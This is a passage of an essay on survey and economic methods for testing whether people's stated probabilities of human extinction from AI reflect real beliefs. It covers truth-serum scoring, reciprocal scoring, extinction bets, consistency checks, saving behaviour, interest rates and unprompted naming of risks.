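*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose. If they predicted on average that 25% would choose it, the answer is "surprisingly common" and its information score is ln(2), or 0.69. If they predicted 75%, the score is −0.41. Respondents earn a second score for predicting the shares accurately. The information score uses the geometric mean of the predictions, which is lower than the ordinary mean when predictions differ. Disagreement therefore raises information scores, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes.

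The method depends on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose a survey has two options, "below 1%" and "1% or more", and people who hold either view expect 60% of respondents to share it. Someone who privately believes "below 1%" expects 60% to choose that option, but also expects the other 40% of respondents to predict that only 40% will choose it, so the average prediction should be about 51%. They therefore expect the honest answer to be more common than predicted and score about 0.16, and the other answer to be less common than predicted and score about −0.16.

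The truth serum rewards people for giving the answer they expect others to underestimate, which need not be the most popular one. Under Prelec's assumptions, that is always their honest answer. One assumption is that everyone starts with the same expectations about how opinions are spread and differs only in their own opinion. But suppose someone with the low view thinks alarm is more widespread than people realise. They expect 30% to choose "below 1%" and the average prediction of that share to be 40%. They would then expect to lose 0.29 by answering honestly and gain 0.15 by answering falsely. After the warnings of September 2026, quite a few people could have been in this position.

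The method also gives people a reason to tell the truth only if everyone else does, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) stresses. If many worried people write 50% as a protest, the scores no longer favour honesty for the rest. The method needs a large group too, since Witkowski and Parkes found a case with three participants in which honesty was not the best strategy. A national poll would easily be large enough.

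Few respondents could work this out themselves, so researchers usually assure them that honesty pays. In 2012, Leslie John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. They told one group that the truth serum "rewards truthful answers" and linked to Prelec's paper, but gave the control group no such assurance. Because the answers were anonymous, the payments went to charity. A difference between the groups could show that the assurance had changed people's answers, but not that it had made them more truthful, because nobody knew what the psychologists had really done. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* concludes that studies like this one provide no evidence that the methods work.

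Studies of what people would pay for something offer a better test, because researchers can compare the answers with real payments. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reports that in one study the truth serum removed this exaggeration for only one of the goods tested. Weaver and Prelec got more promising results in 2013, when the serum worked better than a solemn oath to tell the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) also cites a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues as showing that the serum makes people's answers to online surveys more honest.

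This is some reason to try it on AI risk, since it might reduce protest and careless answers. But it can only encourage people to report an opinion they already have.

### Reciprocal scoring

Older peer prediction methods reward people for answers that help to predict what a randomly chosen other person will say. Honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that there are usually other equilibria, and that some of them reward people at least as well for answers that contain no information. For example, if everyone writes 10% because they have all heard that number, they all earn the full reward.

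Reciprocal scoring tries to solve this by choosing the participants carefully. In the procedure Karger and colleagues describe, a researcher recruits forecasters with excellent track records, divides them into separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The researcher can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about the year 2100.

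In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Each of these numbers is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect to reach her number if they do it too, 500 million is the only equilibrium.

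*Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using the concept of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If all forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose. For extinction from AI, though, a quick search turns up well-known estimates of 5% or 10%, and participants might choose one of these simply because the other team has seen it too.

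Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that had answers by the end of the month, such as the number of COVID-19 cases, the weather and the oil price. They randomly assigned 1,284 people from Prolific to three groups and gave the same questions to a fourth group of 17 superforecasters. In each Prolific group, five people could win $100. The error score in the table is relative to the average of the group whose winners were chosen at random, and lower is better.

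| Group | People | What decided the prize | Median error score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Luck | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Quadratic scoring | 423 | Closeness to what happened | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to what happened | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did about as well as people who tried to match reality, and clearly better than people whose winnings depended on luck. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes participants considered possible, the superforecaster-matching group did slightly worse than the group with quadratic scoring. The study has not been peer reviewed, but it had a control group and a preregistered plan.

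The 2021 study shows that reciprocal scoring can make people work harder on questions they can look up. Whether it works equally well for unprecedented events is much less certain. The participants and the superforecasters could both check last week's case numbers, which gave them a good reason to arrive at similar answers. In a second study, two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' predictions converged, and Karger and colleagues consider the teams' recommendations sensible in hindsight, but a shared mistake could also make predictions converge.

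A more basic limitation is that predicting other people's answers is a different task from reporting one's own belief. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 5% but knows that superforecasters tend to say 0.38% should write 0.38% to win the prize. Likewise, in a survey of the public, a person who believes 0.1% but thinks most people exaggerate should write something like 11%.

The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* makes this easy to see. Forecasters in it care both about being right, with weight *a*, and about matching the others, with weight *b*. Their best report is

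(*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected answer of the others) / (*a* + *b*)

In the model, everybody's information is unbiased, so people expect others to give the same estimate as their own, and they report it honestly. But if someone believes 0.1%, expects others to say 11% and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right, they should report 8.3%. If a larger prize makes them care nine times as much, they should report 9.9%. Raising the prize therefore makes people's reports less informative about their own beliefs when they think others are biased.

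Karger and colleagues are aware of this, and rely on superforecasters partly because participants then have little reason to expect bias from the other team. They also consider a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language and might ignore it because the other team won't know about it. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams can thus help with private information, but a forecaster who finds the arguments for AI risk more persuasive than everyone else does will still earn more by hiding that view.

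For long-range questions, Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's. A public survey could do the same. Researchers who study willingness to pay sometimes ask how the average respondent would answer. This might help people who are afraid of sounding hysterical, because they can attribute the alarming number to somebody else. But a respondent who says 5% for themselves and 20% for others may be hiding their own fear or may sincerely think other people worry too much.

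### Bets paid in advance

People can bet on extinction if the person who expects it gets the money up front. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth.

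Financially, this is a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if he is right. If *p* is his credence that the world will end in time and *d* is the yearly rate at which he discounts future money after inflation, he breaks even when

100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *d*)¹³

With a discount rate of 2%, this gives a credence of about 35%, and with a rate of 5%, about 6%. People with credences of 10% and 30% could therefore both find the bet attractive, or both unattractive, depending on how much they prefer money now to money later. The same calculation for the lender shows only that Caplan's credence was probably below these values, and he considers the danger fanciful anyway.

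Caplan himself called the bet primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could double his money in 13 years without Yudkowsky. He would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if the world ended. The price therefore hardly depended on the bet's supposed subject. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

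Yudkowsky's reason for betting was also unusual. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. Half in jest, he wanted to exploit this by getting Caplan to bet on humanity's survival. He said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

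In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date in 2030. The money again doubles, but in less than four years, so this shorter bet reveals more about the borrower's beliefs. The table shows the credence at which the borrower breaks even in each bet, with the second bet's term rounded up to four years.

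| Discount rate after inflation | 2017 bet, 13 years | 2026 bet, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Profitable at any credence | 27% |

Someone who accepts the second bet purely for the money must either think the end of the world is quite likely or be desperate for cash, because the bet works like a loan at about 19% annual interest after inflation. But a person who could borrow at a lower rate from a bank should do that instead, however likely they think the end of the world is. Such a person may accept the bet mainly to show others that they are serious. In that case, the size of the bet partly reflects how much they will pay for publicity, and neither the odds nor the amount shows how likely they think the end of the world is.

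The lender also has to trust the borrower for years. At a 2% discount rate, the bet would have been worthwhile for Caplan if he put the probability of extinction below 35% and was certain that Yudkowsky would pay. If he thought there was an 80% chance of payment, that threshold would have fallen to 19%. Requiring the borrower to set aside $200 would remove this risk, but it would also remove the point of the bet for the borrower, who could no longer spend the money before the world ended.

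Such bets are practically useless for measuring the public's much smaller probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction within 13 years should be willing to pay only about 0.16 percentage points more interest per year than someone who sees no risk. At 11%, the difference is about 0.9 points. How strongly people prefer money now to money later varies by far more than that for other reasons. Asking the same person about loans of different lengths doesn't solve the problem, because a constant yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

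A bet comes closer to the actual disagreement if the pessimist repays the money only when dangerous AI arrives and humanity survives it. A commenter on Caplan's post said he made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2008, paying $10 to receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created superintelligent AI without aligning it and the world was not destroyed. Apart from the delay, the bet makes sense for Yudkowsky only if he puts his chance of having to pay below 1%. He might think so because he expects such an AI to destroy the world or because he doubts that anyone will build it, so even this bet doesn't show how dangerous he thinks it would be. It also has no end date, so the discount rate could again matter more than anything else.

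### Consistency checks

Researchers cannot yet check people's answers about extinction against reality, but they can check whether each person's answers are consistent. Extinction within 50 years cannot be less likely than extinction within 10. If extinction can have only one cause, its total probability cannot be lower than the sum of the probabilities for separate causes. Someone who gives 5% for all causes but 4% for AI, 3% for nuclear war and 2% for pandemics has made a mistake, because the parts add up to 9%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock consider such checks especially valuable for extreme events with probabilities close to zero, where even careful forecasters can be erratic.

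Each of the Forecasting Research Institute's two surveys looks reasonable on its own, and the 600,000-fold difference for AI appears only when they are compared. A good check therefore asks people for the same probability in two formats, with unrelated questions in between so that they don't just convert their first answer. Half of the respondents should see the formats in reverse order. Even if the answers are consistent, they are not necessarily sincere or accurate.

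Paying people for matching answers would mostly reward memory and arithmetic, although the researcher could pay them on the spot. Someone who made up 10% the first time could earn the full amount by writing "1 in 10" the second time.

Showing people their contradiction and asking what they meant would be more informative. A respondent might read: "You said 2%, which is 1 in 50. You also said 1 in 30 million. Which is closer to what you think?" The possible replies should include "neither" and "I don't know". If most people disown the percentage and say they only meant to give a small number, this would support the view that they overstate their beliefs. If they say they lost track of the zeros, the percentages deserve more trust. If many choose "I don't know", they may not have a true credence to elicit.

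People may also try to please the researcher by choosing a number halfway between their two answers, but the halfway point depends on the format. Between 2% and 1 in 30 million, it is about 1% if they average the percentages, and about 1 in 15 million if they average the X's in "1 in X". On a scale where each factor of ten counts equally, it is about 1 in 39,000. A compromise is no better than the original answers unless people can give a reason for it. The comparison with coin tosses can serve as a check, because it uses neither percentages nor a blank to fill in. Someone who settles on 2% should also think extinction more likely than six heads in a row (1 in 64), and someone who settles on 1 in 30 million should think it less likely than 20 heads in a row (about 1 in a million).

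Asking respondents to describe the probability in words can add another rough check. In the studies behind *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, researchers used people's comparisons of probability words to place "improbable" at about 15%, but the cancer specialists who later used the scale tended to read it as 5% or less. The specialists rarely call anything impossible when they talk to patients, so they also use "improbable" for that meaning. A respondent who gives extinction a 15% probability may therefore be consistent in calling it "improbable", but probably not in calling it "practically impossible".

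Karger told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", referring to experts and superforecasters. Showing them the contradictions in their forecasts would be at least as interesting as doing the same with the public. Experts and superforecasters are used to revising their forecasts and explaining why, so they may be better able to say which of two incompatible numbers they would defend.

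## What behaviour reveals about belief

Another way to check a stated number is to look at what people do, as the reader did in objecting to AI Impacts' median of 11%. Believing that number should change some behaviours more than others.

### Savings, careers and children

Suppose the 11% covers the next 75 years and the risk is the same every year. The yearly risk *h* then follows from

(1 − *h*)⁷⁵ = 0.89

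which gives about 0.16%. The average adult in the US has roughly a 1% chance of dying in any given year, more than six times as much. For a 30-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is only around 0.15%, the danger from AI would about double it. But the same doubling happens naturally by the mid-40s, and people don't stop saving for retirement when they turn 45.

For a saver, a small risk of extinction works like a small fee. Money saved for 30 years has a 4.6% chance of becoming useless in that time. An investment fund that charges 0.16% a year costs about as much, and many funds charge more. A four-year degree that pays off over the following 40 years loses a little under 4% of its expected value.

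Even if the risk is concentrated in the next decade or two, an 11% chance of extinction means at most an 11% chance that it makes savings useless. Roughly 15% of Americans who reach 20 die before 65, and hardly anyone gives that as a reason not to have a pension.

The effect on a decision to have children is similarly modest. An 11% risk of extinction, spread evenly over time, would reduce a newborn's life expectancy by about four years. That is less than the current gap between the US and Switzerland, which leads few Americans to forgo having children. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is 11% could therefore save, study and raise a family much like someone who believes it is zero.

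### What removing the risk would be worth

The argument from behaviour looks much stronger when applied to spending on safety. Economists measure how much people value small reductions in their risk of death, for example by comparing wages in safe and dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The *value of a statistical life* is then $10 million, which is close to the figures US government agencies use.

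At that value, removing a yearly risk of 0.155% is worth about $15,500 a year to each person. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of extinction over 75 years | Yearly risk | Chance that money saved for 30 years becomes useless | Value of removing the risk, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92% | 24% | $92,000 |
| 15% | 0.22% | 6.3% | $21,600 |
| 11% | 0.16% | 4.6% | $15,500 |
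| 5% | 0.07% | 2.0% | $6,800 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.4% | $1,300 |
| 1 in 30 million | Practically zero | Practically zero | Less than half a cent |

The last row uses the public's median for extinction from AI in the 1-in-X form. Most people spend nothing to reduce the risk from AI. One would expect this if they believed the risk was 1 in 30 million, but it seems hard to reconcile with a belief that the risk is 11%.

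The calculation becomes unreliable for high probabilities. Few people could pay $92,000 a year for anything. Estimates of the value of a statistical life also come mostly from much smaller risks, often a few in 100,000 a year, while 0.155% is 155 in 100,000. But the amounts in the table cover only the risk to a person's own life. Removing the risk should be worth more to people who also care about their children or strangers. Across the world's population, a yearly risk of 0.155% amounts to nearly 13 million expected deaths a year, more than cancer causes.

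### Why people may still pay nothing

Nobody can eliminate the risk by spending $15,500. Suppose a donation of that size to safety research reduced the yearly risk by a millionth of its current level. The donor's own benefit would be worth about 1.6 cents a year. If the other 260 million or so adults in the US placed the same value on their lives, their combined benefit would be about $4 million a year. The donation would therefore be worth far more to the country than it cost, even though the donor would get almost none of that benefit.

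Each person benefits from safety work whether or not they pay for it, so they can leave the cost to others. National defence has the same problem, and countries fund it through taxes because voluntary donations would fall far short. People who donate nothing to AI safety may therefore believe the risk is tiny, or that it is large but their money would make no difference. They may also not know where to send it.

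*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) removes this problem by modelling a benevolent planner who decides for everyone. Even in a scenario where the long-run extinction risk seems almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it. The share is especially high if the planner is patient and expects AI to bring rapid growth, because more is then at stake. These results show how much a society might rationally give up, but they don't predict what an individual who can't decide for everyone would do.

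Political opinions are a fairer test of belief than donations, because supporting a law requires almost no sacrifice. They also fit the public's stated probabilities better. In the Politico poll of September 2026, for example, 48% wanted to pause AI development. But because support requires so little, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can also favour a pause, perhaps to protect jobs.

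A survey could describe a referendum on a yearly tax that would remove the risk, and show different people different amounts, such as $50, $500 or $5,000. Everyone would have to pay the tax, so nobody could leave the cost to others. People who put the risk at 11% should accept even $5,000 if they can afford it, while those who put it at 1 in 30 million should reject $50 unless they care a great deal about other people. Respondents might still overstate what they would pay, because the money would be imaginary.

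### Fear of nuclear war and saving

The best precedent comes from the Cold War. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the chance of a world war within 10 years was 50% or higher. By 1989 the share had dropped to 29%. A 50% chance over 10 years works out to 6.7% a year, over 40 times the yearly risk from AI that an answer of 11% implies. If any fear of catastrophe affects saving, this one should have.

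Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that a greater threat of nuclear war shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to postpone consumption. He added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving in the postwar US. According to a grant summary on Grantome, Americans had unusually high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates among industrialized countries. The summary describes earlier research as supporting a link, "but not conclusively", and proposes a survey designed to test it.

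Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who considered nuclear war more likely were less likely to be net savers. Their fear was also related to plans to save less and to changes in how much they actually saved. These relationships remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

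The result supports a link between fear and saving, but the link could be weak. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that the analysis covered 431 people. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation of about 0.09 is enough for significance at the usual 5% level, and it would account for less than 1% of the differences between people.

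Two other studies looked at whole countries. Russett (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, worked with several co-authors on a time series of opinion polls and on a measure of elite opinion from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They found that expectations of war significantly reduced American saving during much of the period from 1948 to 1993. Slemrod had also compared 19 developed countries in the 1980s, and Chow and colleagues describe the result as a suggestive negative correlation between fear and saving. (They describe the correlations in the American studies as positive, which must be a slip, since the studies themselves report that people who feared war saved less.)

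None of this establishes that fear of war caused low saving. Pessimistic or impatient people may both expect war and save little, and a telephone survey can measure such traits only roughly. Countries differ in pensions, taxes and access to credit as well as in fear of war. The US personal saving rate also fell during the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, so any boost from reduced fear must have been smaller than the effect of other changes.

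Nuclear war is also an imperfect model for extinction, because many people would survive most nuclear wars, and anyone who expects to survive has a reason to save more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in an earlier post on the same subject that the nuclear studies have severe limitations as evidence about extinction risk.

Even if we accept the studies, they give little support to the argument from unchanged behaviour. If the effect on saving is proportional to the yearly risk, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 11% over 75 years should react about one-fortieth as strongly as someone who put the chance of world war at 50% over 10 years. A survey of a few hundred people would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Finding no relationship between stated AI risk and saving would therefore not be evidence that people don't mean 11%.

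### Responses to a shorter life

Chow and colleagues review several studies showing that people change their plans when they face a large risk of dying early. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment in Malawi, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. The experiment is especially relevant because it changed people's beliefs without changing their health.

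People also tend to get less education when they expect shorter lives. Carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease have a life expectancy of around 60, and those who learn earlier that they carry it are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, and each additional year of life expectancy increased years of education by 3%.

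A Huntington's diagnosis makes the loss close to certain, so if people reacted in proportion, an 11% chance of a comparable loss would reduce college completion by about 3.3 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take two groups of around 3,600 people each, one that believes the chance is 11% and one that believes it is zero. The groups would also have to be alike in every other way, which is unlikely, since people who worry about AI may differ in age, education and politics.

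No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people who state a higher probability of extinction from AI save less, leave education earlier, have fewer children, donate more or vote differently. A good study would follow the same people over several years, because changes within a person are more informative than differences between people. Researchers should also ask participants when they expect the danger, since someone who sees an 11% chance of extinction in the next five years has more reason to change their plans than someone who sees the same chance in the 2090s.

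Such a study would need to separate fear of extinction from other expectations about AI. A person who expects to lose their job to a machine may save more, and one who expects AI to make everyone rich may save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes a further motive to save. In its model, wealth determines who will control the labour of future AI systems, so people compete for it by saving extremely large shares of their income. According to the paper, this probably overstates how real people would react. But even a weak form of this motive could offset the effect of fear of extinction and leave saving unchanged.

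### Interest rates and investors' beliefs

If many people expected the world to end, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this reasoning to AI. They use the Ramsey rule, which links the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to how people value the future. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *θ* × growth rate

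where *θ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. Growth raises the rate because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. With their baseline numbers, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year, which some researchers think AI could bring, would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

Actual rates were far lower. The 30-year real rate in the US averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not think it highly probable that AI would transform the economy or destroy humanity in the next 30–50 years, or they were badly wrong.

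Under this rule, however, an 11% risk of extinction over 75 years, or about 0.16% a year, adds only 0.16 percentage points to the interest rate. The US 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and had risen by at least ten times that much by December for other reasons. Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but they cannot show whether anyone believes in an 11% chance of extinction.

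Interest rates are an even poorer guide to the beliefs of the general public. They depend roughly on the average belief of investors weighted by wealth, while a poll gives each person equal weight. If the richest tenth of the population own 70% of the wealth and put the risk at 1%, and the other nine tenths put it at 15%, the wealth-weighted average is only 5.2%. Large institutions also own many bonds and have to follow rules about what they buy, whatever their managers believe.

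An investor who expects extinction also has little to gain from betting on it in the bond market, because they would have little or no time to spend the winnings. They can spend more of their money now, but few investors are rich enough to move a whole market by doing so.

Changes in interest rates after AI news could be more informative than the level of rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bonds around the release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points around a release and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. On its face, this is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of extinction were growing.

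However, money would be worthless to investors both if humanity died out and if AI made everything so abundant that nobody needed it. Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and show that they have identical effects on asset prices in their model. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors consider doom less likely, consider bliss less likely, or expect slower growth.

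If beliefs about doom and bliss caused the whole fall, the average release lowered their combined yearly probability by about 0.13 percentage points, almost as much as the entire yearly risk implied by an answer of 11%. Fifteen releases would have lowered it by about two percentage points in total, unless other news raised it in between. Investors probably did not start with a yearly probability that high, so lower growth expectations or causes outside the model probably explain much of the fall.

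The statistical evidence also depends on release dates being as good as random. In a later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi still find that the mean and median responses of yields were negative and lasted for weeks.

Economists disagree about whether transformative AI should raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If the model is right, investors could expect rapid growth even when interest rates are low.

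### What comes to mind without prompting

Researchers can test belief more easily by asking what comes to mind than by tracking what people buy or save. The Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, without giving them a list. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI.

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults a similar question about the next 100 years (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). They used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked the sorting by hand and adjusted the results to match the British population. They estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI. The table compares their results with those of a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

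| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

Almost twice as many people chose AI from YouGov's list as named it on their own in the open survey, even though most people in the open survey gave three causes and YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen only about two on average. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until a survey mentions it but then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but fear it sounds silly. Seeing AI on a list would show them that it is an acceptable answer.

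No later survey seems to have repeated the open question, so these results cannot show how many people would name AI after the warnings of September 2026. The share could well have risen because AI was in the news, even if nobody had changed their estimate of the risk.

A danger can come to mind easily even if people don't think it is likely. A quarter of the British respondents named cosmic events, although astronomers know of no asteroid that is both large enough to end humanity and likely to hit Earth in the next century. Films about asteroids and the story of the dinosaurs may have made the idea familiar.

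Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI, even though their party's manifesto did not raise concerns about it. Elsey and Moss suggest that this may just reflect the limit of three answers, because these voters named climate change much less often and so had more room for AI. Elsey and Moss also stress that their survey shows only which dangers people named, not how probable they considered them.

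Combining the dangers people name with the probabilities they state is more informative. Someone who gives AI a 15% chance of causing human extinction, but doesn't count it among the three most likely causes, must think each of those three is at least as likely as AI. Since humanity can die out only once, the four probabilities add up to at least 60%. In the June 2023 poll, half of Americans gave AI 15% or more, while only about 7% named it in the Observatory's survey. If the two samples held similar views, at least 43% of people must have given AI 15% or more without considering it a top-three cause. To be consistent, all of them should have put the probability of extinction this century at 60% or more.

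That seems very unlikely, since only 13% of people in the 2018 study gave at least a 50% chance of extinction from all causes within 100 years. The samples come from different years, and some people may have kept quiet about AI for fear of sounding silly. But the simplest explanation is that many people had not thought of AI as a likely cause of extinction until a survey asked for its probability, and then came up with 15% on the spot.

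A survey could test whether the probabilities people give for AI reflect beliefs they already had by asking them first to name three things that could cause human extinction, then to give probabilities for AI and several other dangers. If someone names nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, then gives AI 15% and nuclear war 3%, the 15% probably reflects the question more than any earlier view.
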